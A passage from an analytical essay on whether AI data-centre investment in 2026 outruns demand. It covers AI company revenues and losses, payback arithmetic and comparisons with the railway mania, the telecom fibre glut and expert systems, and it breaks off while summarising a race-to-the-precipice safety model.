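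A company that orders too little can also rent compute at short notice. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion this way in the third quarter of 2026, which contributed to an operating loss that quarter. Rijo quotes its explanation that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Still, if short-term compute costs 50% more, a company loses 50 cents instead of a dollar for each dollar of shortfall, and the ratio drops to one third. This option depends on someone else having spare capacity, which is least likely when every AI company is short at once.

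The executives' argument also applies to each company separately. Rivals that each build heavily to win the same customers can still build too much in total.

Part of the loss from over-investing would fall on people who did not make the decision. Zuckerberg would lose money as a large shareholder in Meta, but other shareholders would bear most of the loss and cannot outvote him. OpenAI's partners finance much of its construction, which is how its planned spending could rise while its projected cash shortfall fell from $305 billion to $278 billion. AIStockWire's tracker lists about $300 billion of compute contracts for Oracle, all with OpenAI. If OpenAI needed less compute, Oracle could be left with the leases and a claim on a customer short of cash. Under-investing looks riskier to a company by comparison when others would bear part of the loss from over-investing.

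### Who needs the promise kept

Suppliers gain the strongest interest in AI developers' promises being believed. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and was still owed $6.0 billion. *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) reports that revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the following quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft is therefore OpenAI's creditor as well as its supplier and shareholder, and public pessimism about OpenAI could make it harder for Microsoft to collect what it is owed.

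Nvidia is also moving beyond selling chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reports that Nvidia will back the first phase of a campus in Pike County, Ohio, with as much as $105 billion. This is apparently the campus that SoftBank's subsidiary is leasing to OpenAI. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts by 2028.

Lenders get back only the loan and interest, even if AI exceeds every forecast and shareholders make a fortune. They therefore need the AI company to survive and pay its rent, but not to build AGI. This gives them good reason to examine contracts and guarantees closely and to be sceptical of essays about AI's future. Once they have made a loan, however, they too may prefer to lend a struggling tenant more rather than write off the original loan.

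Governments can have a financial or political stake in AI companies' success. The state investment funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi are among Anthropic's backers, so those governments gain directly when its shares rise. Some leaders have put their reputations behind projects, as President Trump did with Stargate. Local officials may have approved power lines, roads or tax breaks for a data center campus, and would have to explain to voters if it stood empty. These officials can still enforce the rules, but they have an extra reason to hope the company's forecasts are right.

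A data centre project becomes harder to abandon once construction is under way. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $44 billion by Epoch AI's figures, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Suppose the owner expects the finished site to bring in $35 billion after running costs. The project is not worth starting. But once the owner has spent the $14 billion on land, buildings and power and cannot recover it (a sunk cost), finishing costs $30 billion and is expected to earn $35 billion, so it makes sense to continue.

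The project still loses $9 billion overall, but an outsider who sees the owner buying chips could easily mistake the purchase for confidence in the original plan. Investors' last good chance to stop comes before the owner is bound to buy the chips. If expected income fell below $30 billion by then, the owner would lose less by leaving the halls empty or selling the site.

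## How far AI spending runs ahead of demand

An owner deciding whether to fill a half-built data centre with chips needs to estimate what customers will pay to use them. Current sales are the best starting point. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Four big technology companies plan about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, but these figures measure different things and cannot be compared directly.

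### Booked, annualised and final

Anthropic's figure is booked revenue, meaning money earned from services already delivered. Rijo gives the amounts as $16,956 million in the third quarter, $11,555 million in the second and $1,382 million a year earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. Percentage growth usually falls as a company gets bigger, but the revenue Anthropic added also fell, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI, and thought growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter.

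OpenAI's $50 billion is annualised revenue. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) explains that companies usually take the revenue of a quarter, a month or even one day and extend it over a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion annualised, although the company had booked only $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. For a fast-growing company, the annualised figure is a better guide to present sales than last year's total, but it assumes that customers keep spending at the same rate. OpenAI would not tell Fortune how it calculates its annualised revenue. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage.

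According to *Wall Street Journal* sources cited by Forlini, OpenAI's rate had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of around $62 billion. The sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model only in mid-November, so it can explain at most part of the pause. Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI's July forecast of $350 billion in revenue for 2030 requires growth of roughly 10% every two months, so it could still be met after one flat period but not after many.

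Neither company's headline revenue shows how much of it comes from final demand. Suppose a law firm pays a start-up $100 for an AI research tool. The start-up pays Anthropic $40 for the model behind it, Anthropic pays Amazon $25 for compute, and Amazon pays Nvidia $15 for chips. The four sellers report $180 of sales between them, but final demand is $100. If the start-up charged the law firm only $30 and covered the rest of its costs with investors' money, Anthropic's revenue would still be $40, but final demand would be $30.

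AI revenue can also understate final demand. If Meta's improved models make Facebook ads work better for a shop, the shop may spend more on advertising, and Meta will record the extra money as advertising revenue.

### Why Anthropic's loss was so large

Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of that loss to an accounting adjustment. The operating loss, which excludes such financing items, was about $1.3 billion.

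Most of the adjustment came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into 1% of a company, and the company's value rises from $100 billion to $900 billion, the note becomes worth about $9 billion. The company records the $8 billion increase as a loss because it owes the investor something more valuable, but it pays out no cash. Anthropic recorded $72.4 billion in such losses in the first half of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

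Cape Fear Advisors describe the other side of this process, in which the investor's gain is the issuer's charge. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic stock. Anthropic's loss grew because investors valued the company more highly. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, since their stake shrinks when the notes become shares. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice. If so, the charges should largely stop.

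The operating result is a better guide to the business. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Third-quarter costs included $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead but needed more than it had expected. The loss therefore came partly from ordering too little compute in advance, although Anthropic may have used some of the short-notice compute for its own research.

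OpenAI's position looks much weaker. Landymore puts its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion, which is probably more than its revenue, since revenue of $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source who says it has $130 billion. At that rate the money would last just under three years.

### What one year's spending has to earn

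Companies write off an asset by spreading its cost over the years in which they expect to use it. If the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 lasts five years, the sum is simple:

$740 billion ÷ 5 years = $148 billion a year to write off

$148 billion ÷ 50% margin = $296 billion of revenue a year

The margin here is the share of revenue left after staff, electricity and other running costs, but before the write-off. The sum treats everyone from the data-centre owner to the company selling the AI as one business, so payments between them cancel out. Both assumptions matter a great deal:

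| Assets last | Revenue needed at a 40% margin | At 50% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $617 billion a year | $493 billion | $411 billion |
| 5 years | $370 billion a year | $296 billion | $247 billion |
| 8 years | $231 billion a year | $185 billion | $154 billion |

Assuming a single lifespan for a whole AI campus is crude, because buildings last much longer than the chips inside them. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a large campus, and buildings and power the rest. If chips last five years and buildings twenty, the revenue needed falls to about $222 billion. If chips last only three years, it rises to about $354 billion.

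The right margin to use is harder to judge. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $0.9 billion a year to run, a small fraction of what it costs to build. Electricity and maintenance therefore take a small part of revenue, and most of the other costs are people, research and sales. PitchBook put Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. Using 44% in the calculation gives $336 billion, but this counts some costs twice, because Anthropic's payments for compute already cover part of its suppliers' write-off.

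The $740 billion includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and the ordinary servers that all four companies have to replace. If a quarter of the spending served other purposes, AI would need to bring in $222 billion rather than $296 billion.

Other adjustments raise the revenue needed. The estimate assumes that owners only get their money back, and a return of 10% a year would raise it to about $390 billion. Owners are also still writing off earlier purchases. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, which adds $82 billion a year in write-offs over five years and brings the revenue needed for both years' spending to $460 billion. If they spent $740 billion every year, they would need almost $1.5 trillion of annual revenue after five years.

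Anthropic and OpenAI have combined annualised revenue of about $118 billion, or 40% of the $296 billion. The revenue figure excludes Google's and Microsoft's own AI sales and gains in advertising and search, but it includes purchases by start-ups spending investors' money. Even with fairly generous allowances, investment is well ahead of the demand that companies can demonstrate so far.

The gap could close quickly. If Anthropic kept growing at 47% a quarter, its annualised revenue alone would pass $300 billion within a year, but its growth has already slowed sharply. The companies would also be buying more chips in the meantime. Van Nieuwerburgh expects American investment of about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year.

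### How widely people use AI, and what they gain

Demand can grow because more people use AI or because existing users pay for more of it. Four Federal Reserve staff economists reviewed the American evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finishing most of the analysis in June 2026. They found that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. This may leave room for growth, but it also raises the question of why so many firms have held back from a cheap and heavily advertised product.

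Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which on the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over twelve months. Companies rarely increase their spending ninefold on something useless, so the retention figure is strong evidence that customers are willing to pay. It is weaker evidence of lasting benefit, because some of these customers may be AI start-ups and others may still be experimenting.

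In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 14% more problems per hour. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard looked for wider effects in Denmark and found almost no change in earnings or recorded hours. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in either study. Neither study measured whether employers got back what they spent on AI, which customers need to know when deciding whether to renew.

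Large returns from AI would eventually show up in productivity statistics. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects so far, and thought the recent rise in American productivity growth probably had causes that predate generative AI. Because most firms barely use AI, small effects are to be expected and are not strong evidence that it fails to pay for itself where firms do use it.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a more direct test, a November 2026 trial of six models on the institute's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the strongest, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's research is not typical office work, and a model can be worth paying for well before it matches an employee. But revenue forecasts that assume AI will replace office workers need it to do more than assist them.

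### Full data centres and rising rents

In autumn 2026, chip use and rental prices did not suggest that builders had overshot demand. Michael Intrator, chief executive of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said on an earnings call that the company was "largely sold out through 2027". Thoelcke (2026) also reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that prices for CoreWeave's older chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter. Oracle said its AI chips were 97.9% in use and that it had renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher.

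The price of old chips is the most informative of these figures, because newer chips had not pushed it down. It also supports assuming a longer lifespan in the payback calculation. According to the television presenter Jim Cramer, Intrator expects to earn more next year from four-year-old Nvidia chips than in any year since CoreWeave bought them. If that lasts, writing off chips over three years is too pessimistic.

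These reports come from companies that want to sell capacity and raise money, although they would find it hard to fake higher prices for long. Cramer also relayed Intrator's claim that CoreWeave was ten times oversubscribed for 2027. In a shortage, buyers may request the same capacity from several suppliers and later cancel the extra requests, so a long queue can shrink quickly.

Oracle had $664 billion of contracted work still to deliver, and about $300 billion of its announced contracts are with OpenAI, which has flat sales and large losses. If all of the OpenAI work is still outstanding, it makes up around 45% of Oracle's backlog.

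Data centres are full today partly because builders ordered their capacity a year or more ago, when they expected less demand. Spending in 2026 will mostly supply customers in 2027 and later. AI companies can therefore be short of compute now while investment runs far ahead of present demand.

### Does use grow faster than prices fall?

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The rate depends heavily on the task, and earlier estimates in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year, on one set of competition mathematics problems, to a thousandfold.

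If every customer kept buying the same quality of AI at these falling prices, usage would have to grow 13-fold a year just to keep revenue level. But customers often switch to better models, so the prices they pay can fall much more slowly, as Anthropic's accounts show. Nolan reports that price reductions with new models and contract discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned, whereas a 13-fold yearly fall would cut prices by nearly half every quarter. At the old prices, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%.

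At Anthropic, use has grown much faster than prices have fallen, though the $600 million may leave out some of the effect of lower prices, such as customers who moved to a cheaper model. OpenAI's revenue stayed flat, so growth in use can have done little more than offset any price cuts in October and November. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Chips are nearly fully used, so actual use has probably grown several-fold too, but spending by final customers may not have kept up.

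### Three readings and what they predict for 2027

The most favourable reading is that demand is strong and supply is short. Rising rents and Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for compute support this reading. OpenAI's flat sales do little to weaken it if its customers went elsewhere, and Forlini reports that Google was gaining market share while Anthropic had won over many business customers. *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* (Chen, 2026) describes delays in construction, power and permits, which would limit sales even when customers are waiting.

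If this reading is right, new data centres will fill as they open in 2027, and rents for a given chip will stay high or fall slowly. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, should recover as cheaper long-term capacity replaces the compute it rented at short notice. Combined sales by AI companies should also grow faster wherever capacity arrives, even if some companies lose ground.

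On a more cautious reading, customers want AI but its builders may not get their money back. CoreWeave, for example, had sold most of its capacity through 2027 and its revenue had risen 168% in a year, yet it lost $1.27 a share in the third quarter. Competition could pass most of the benefit of cheaper AI to customers, as happens in many industries that sell useful but similar products. Van Nieuwerburgh also warns that investors face the risks of obsolete equipment and dependence on a few tenants.

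Under this reading, usage will keep growing in 2027, but write-offs will grow faster than revenue. Cloud companies' profit margins should fall even if their data centres are full, and some companies will write off chips over a shorter period. Builders would postpone projects but not cancel most of them. In November 2026 the investment manager Stephanie Link suggested that spending on data centres by 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion instead of $7 trillion. Such a cut would be consistent with this reading, but construction delays could also cause one.

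The most pessimistic of the three holds that demand depends partly on the boom itself. Start-ups buy AI with investors' money, suppliers finance their customers, and rising share prices make both easier. Rising share prices also make households wealthier, which encourages them to spend. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the American economy with a simulated one that had no data-centre boom. The construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the effect of higher share prices brought the total to about 0.6%. Furman found signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

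Furman's estimate comes from one model, as the article acknowledges, and it measures the effect on the whole economy, not on AI spending. But it implies that about half of the boost could disappear with the gains in share prices. In the model, a collapse of the boom would have roughly the opposite effect, but faster. On the pessimistic reading, several kinds of demand will therefore weaken together if funding tightens in 2027. Start-ups would cut their AI bills first, AI companies would then order less compute, and chip rents would fall abruptly instead of gradually. Sales to established companies that pay for AI from their ordinary budgets should hold up much better, which would show how much of the demand had depended on investors.

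These readings can each be right about part of the market. A hospital may need the AI it buys, while its supplier runs at a loss and rents compute alongside start-ups that will not survive the next funding round. OpenAI's trouble completing a $20 billion funding round could provide an early test. If OpenAI ordered less compute and other customers bought the freed capacity at similar prices, that would be good evidence of a shortage. If they bought it only at much lower prices, it would be doubtful that the investment could pay off. If other buyers cut their orders at the same time, the investment boom had probably been supporting much of the demand.

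## Earlier booms in which investment outran demand

British railways in 1845 had paying customers and fast-growing sales, much as AI companies do now. *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’* (Campbell, 2010) reports that passenger receipts on the ten largest lines rose by 41% between 1843 and 1846, although those companies had opened only 25% more track. Investors concluded that the country needed many more railways. They were eventually right, but most investors in the new lines lost money.

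### The railway mania

During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, promoters needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the permits record the boom year by year. Parliament approved 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Companies never built some of these lines and took years to build the others, so spending did not peak until 1847, at about £44 million, compared with a national government budget of about £50 million. These figures come from Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

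Odlyzko's main argument concerns the railway industry's total revenue, which was £6 million in 1845. To earn the returns that investors hoped for on all the track they were financing, railways would have needed about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, which required growth of roughly 47% a year. Railways had grown at a similar rate in the 1830s, when the industry was small. But by 1845 their revenue already exceeded 1% of GDP, and ten times as much would have matched the country's entire tax bill. Revenue instead grew about 14% a year, reaching £15 million in 1852.

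Specialists called traffic takers estimated the revenue of a proposed railway from the traffic already on nearby roads and canals. Their estimates had been remarkably accurate in the 1830s, but the method did not allow for competition from other new railways. Each forecast could therefore look reasonable while the total was impossible, and hardly anyone had added the forecasts up. AI companies that each plan to win half of the same market would be making the same mistake.

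The new lines also cost more and earned less than promised. According to Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, promoters promised to build for about £20,000 a mile and earn about £2,000 a mile each year, or 10% of the building cost before running expenses. Actual costs were typically 50% to 100% higher, and most new lines earned £1,000 to £1,500 a mile, or 2.5% to 5% of their cost. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. By then, the novelist Charlotte Brontë's shares, which had originally cost £50 and once traded at £120, were worth £20.

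Odlyzko found that false accounts hid the railways' poor returns for a while but did not cause them. Popular histories often blame fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who falsified accounts and stole from his shareholders, but even honestly run companies lost much of their profit because they too had built or bought weak branch lines. Investors kept paying long after their enthusiasm had gone because only a finished line would earn anything.

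Campbell disputes that railway share prices were irrational. For each of 417 weeks between 1843 and 1850, Campbell compared established railways with banks, canals, insurers and other companies, and found that railway shares were no more expensive than the others after allowing for dividends, future dividend growth and risk. After share prices rose, railway dividends also rose, from 4.3% of the shares' face value in 1843 to 7.2% in mid-1847, before falling to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

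Campbell's result is decent evidence that buyers of established railways were paying attention to profits. It is much weaker evidence about the construction boom, because Campbell left out the new companies promoted during the mania. The result also depends on dividend growth that investors in 1845 could only guess. If that growth is left out, railway shares look overpriced for 31 to 110 weeks, depending on the calculation.

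Investors in 1845 had heard plenty of warnings, but they also remembered the railway boom of the mid-1830s. Railway shares had soared and then crashed, and critics had called the lines a failure, but the lines became profitable a few years later. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) treats that episode as a rare case of a wildly speculative boom that rewarded its investors. People who had seen the sceptics proved wrong once had some reason to ignore them in 1845.

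### Traffic doubling every 100 days

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies justified laying huge amounts of fibre-optic cable by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, traffic was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, that would multiply traffic by about 8, compared with nearly 2,000 at the rate the companies claimed.

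| Time elapsed | Growth if traffic doubles every 100 days | Growth if traffic doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 158 times | 4 times |
| 3 years | 1,980 times | 8 times |

A company that planned for the claimed rate would therefore have had about 250 times as much capacity as it needed after three years.

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months had been roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online. Odlyzko showed that it could not have stayed true. At the end of 1994 the main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month. If traffic had doubled every three months for the next six years, it would have grown 17 million times. That would have been about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. Most users had modems that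 carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

Dreazen's 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced the first formal appearance of the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days to a 1997 paper from the software company Inktomi, which quoted Mike O'Dell, chief scientist of the internet carrier UUNet. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated the claim as fact on page 2 and attributed it to UUNet only on page 8. The Associated Press then attributed the claim to the government.

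By 2000 Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had written in a book that internet traffic was doubling every 90 days. James Crowe, who ran the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not possibly keep up.

UUNet's figure may have described the capacity of its own network, as its owner, WorldCom, later said. O'Dell wrote in November 2000 that traffic doubled every year but that UUNet had to double its capacity about every four months to carry it. He measured capacity by distance as well as volume, so a link across the country counted for far more than an equally fast one across a city. If so, people who repeated the claim mistook a measure of supply for one of demand. Anyone who cites gigawatts of planned data centres as proof of demand for AI makes the same mistake.

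Outsiders could not easily check how much traffic the internet carried. The National Science Foundation monitored traffic on the main network until private carriers took over, and CAIDA's *what happened instead of measurement* says there was no real data after 1995. Carriers often treated their figures as trade secrets, according to Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery*, so analysts had to work from partial and sometimes inaccurate information.

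Many insiders knew the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network engineers what they had believed at the time, and summarised their replies. Veterans at large carriers had been sure of this by the late 1990s. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession, and the claim was also useful when they wanted money for new equipment. Managers at the carrier Genuity feared that contradicting it would make people think Genuity was losing market share.

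Odlyzko had seen something similar while working at AT&T. In late 2000 he persuaded the managers of its internet service that total internet traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the company was gaining on its rivals. Many of the managers seemed disappointed, because the claim that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get resources. An accepted promise had become an obligation to build, as van Lente's theory describes, although nobody had measured the growth that the companies were trying to match.

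Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies installed enough fibre to increase its total length fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* therefore estimates that potential capacity grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. Dreazen reported that only 2.7% of installed American fibre was in use and that the price of capacity had fallen by an average of 65% a year for two years, or 88% in total. Most of the long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy.

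Some in the industry objected that these figures exaggerated the glut, because a cable can't carry data until someone attaches lasers and receivers to it. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001) cites data from the consultancy TeleChoice showing more than 63% of routes between major American cities at or near capacity. Most of the fibre could be unused even on full routes if companies had bought far more cable than equipment.

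### Expert systems and the "AI winters"

AI had its own boom and bust with expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules that imitate a specialist's decisions. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and by the mid-1980s XCON was reportedly saving the company about $25 million a year. Promoters expected similar success in medicine, chemistry and the search for minerals.

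In *Artificial intelligence*, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023) used policy documents and 19 expert interviews to study how this promise reached Germany. In 1980 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told the German Informatics Society that the method had great economic potential. Japan's trade ministry, which had earlier backed the successful memory-chip programme, launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason with logical rules. Hirsch-Kreinsen credits the project with starting an international race. The American defence research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. The programme's aims included a self-driving military vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots.

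Expert systems spread much more slowly than their promoters had forecast. People had to write and maintain every rule, and the programs coped badly with cases the rules did not cover. By the end of the 1980s, German companies were cutting their AI research and officials had become sceptical. In America, DARPA reduced its support. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, examined start-ups from the period, including Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which sold computers built to run AI programs. The market for these computers collapsed when ordinary workstations became fast enough to do the same job for less.

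Histories of AI usually describe two "AI winters", one in the 1970s and another after the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* that the first did not happen. His lecture slides show that membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse. But membership is a better measure of interest than of funding, and Britain did cut its support for AI research after a critical official report in 1973. Haigh accepts that the second winter was real, and describes it in Communications of the ACM as a two-decade slump.

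That slump was uneven. Hirsch-Kreinsen calls the 1990s in Germany a period of consolidation, when researchers made fewer grand promises but kept working on machine learning and neural networks, the method behind today's models. The boom had left Germany with institutes that one leading researcher considered unequalled in Europe.

Galanos (2023), in the University of Edinburgh thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the metaphor of an AI winter. AI is a bundle of techniques, and some continue to improve while others lose their funding. The word "winter" also implies that another one must come. Galanos argues that hype moves between groups of people instead of dying out, for example when researchers rename their methods or when people outside the field take them up. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, who said that hype could harm their research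 by raising expectations too high, though many admitted exaggerating slightly to win funding.

### The hype cycle

In 1995 the consultancy Gartner introduced the hype cycle, a forecasting tool based on the idea of boom and disappointment. It plots expectations for a technology over time. Expectations climb after an initial breakthrough to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover gradually as users learn what the technology is good for, and level off when it is in wide use. Gartner's analysts decide where on the curve each technology belongs.

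Researchers have found little support for a standard hype curve. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared case studies of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the patterns varied a great deal, as did each field's ability to cope with disappointment. Three cases cannot show how common the standard pattern is, but they show that other patterns exist. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) examined Gartner's own records of where it had placed technologies over the years, and found that these did not fit the model consistently.

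In a rough count in 2024, *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, gloom and wide adoption. Many others spread without a slump. Of those that do slump, it estimated that about six in ten never recover.

An investor who trusts Gartner's curve may therefore treat a slump as a stage on the way to success, although failure is more common. The curve can also mislead in the other direction. Gartner moved generative AI into the trough in 2025, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue then grew about twelvefold in a year. The curve tracks expectations, which can move in the opposite direction from sales, so it is a poor guide to whether customers will pay.

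### What overbuilding leaves behind

Britain's railways kept growing long after the mania. The network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, and by 1905 annual revenue in Britain and Ireland was £109 million, far above the £60 million that investors had implicitly expected half a century earlier. But the mania also shaped where the lines went. In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), the historian William Quinn says it left Britain with a very inefficient network, which has caused problems ever since. Other European countries relied more on central planning.

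Unused fibre lost little value while idle, because its owners could attach newer and faster equipment when customers arrived. Level 3 raised $500 million from investors led by Warren Buffett and started buying weaker rivals. Carriers that had shed their debts in bankruptcy could charge less than those that had not. In effect, the original shareholders and lenders had paid for capacity that others later got cheaply.

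An AI data centre would keep much less of its value. Suppose demand collapsed and a one-gigawatt site, with $30 billion of computing hardware and $14 billion of everything else, stood idle for five years. If the hardware lasts five years and the rest twenty, the hardware would be worth almost nothing and the rest about $10.5 billion, a little under a quarter of the site's original cost. A buyer could still use the building and its power connection, but would have to buy new chips.

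Chips may last longer than that, since CoreWeave raised its rents on older ones in 2026. But it did so during a shortage, so the increase does not show what old chips would be worth in a glut. In the 1980s, cheaper general-purpose machines wiped out the value of specialised AI computers that still worked. AI companies would also leave behind trained engineers, published methods and finished models, which cost far less to run than to develop.

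Harford reports that the economist William Nordhaus estimated American companies kept only 3.7% of the value created by their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with the rest going mostly to consumers. Investors in AI could therefore lose heavily on something that benefits society. But the estimate is an average across all kinds of innovation, and it cannot justify a data centre whose chips become obsolete before anyone needs them.

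### How far the comparisons hold

Famous manias are a biased sample, because people remember spectacular failures. Odlyzko notes that historians seldom mention the successful railway boom of the 1830s, even though it was about half the size of the one that followed. Forecasts that prove too low also attract little attention. In the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey predicted that America would have 800,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was more than 100 million. Someone who judged AI only by the best-known bubbles would overestimate its chance of failure.

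The expert systems of the 1980s disappointed because they could not do what their sellers had promised. AI models have improved greatly since 2022 and have become much cheaper for a given quality, so a repeat of that failure looks unlikely. The railway boom of the 1840s is a more worrying comparison. Shareholders lost money even though the trains worked and passengers kept coming, because companies had built too much track at too high a cost.

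Odlyzko's comparison of revenue with GDP is more favourable to AI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue of about $118 billion is roughly 0.4% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Railway revenue had passed 1% of British GDP before investors counted on a tenfold increase. Ten times the AI companies' revenue would be about 4%. That is not impossible, since British railways reached 6% in 1905, but they took about sixty years from 1845 to get there.

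Odlyzko is unimpressed by comparisons between railways and AI. He told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were supposed to do. A traffic taker could count the wagons on a road and estimate how many would switch to rail. The nearest equivalent for AI is employers' total spending on office work, and nobody can yet tell how much of that work will switch to AI.

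## How a shared promise turns into a race

Nobody yet knows how much office work will switch to AI, and companies are usually careful when they cannot tell how large a market will be. They have less reason to be careful if they expect whoever gets there first to take most of it. Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth $100 billion. If they will split it evenly no matter who finishes first, a few months' lead is worth little. If the first company gets $90 billion and the other $10 billion, the same lead is worth $80 billion.

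Today's market is closer to the even split, because rivals often match a new model within months. People who expect a winner-take-most prize usually base that view on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems. If that worked well enough, a small lead could widen with each generation of models until nobody could close it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark sees a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

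AI systems are getting better at research. In a test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they reproduced research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. But a company that automates its research may not gain a lasting lead, because its rivals would be automating theirs too, so faster research at one company is weak evidence that the gap between companies will widen.

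### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how such a prize affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

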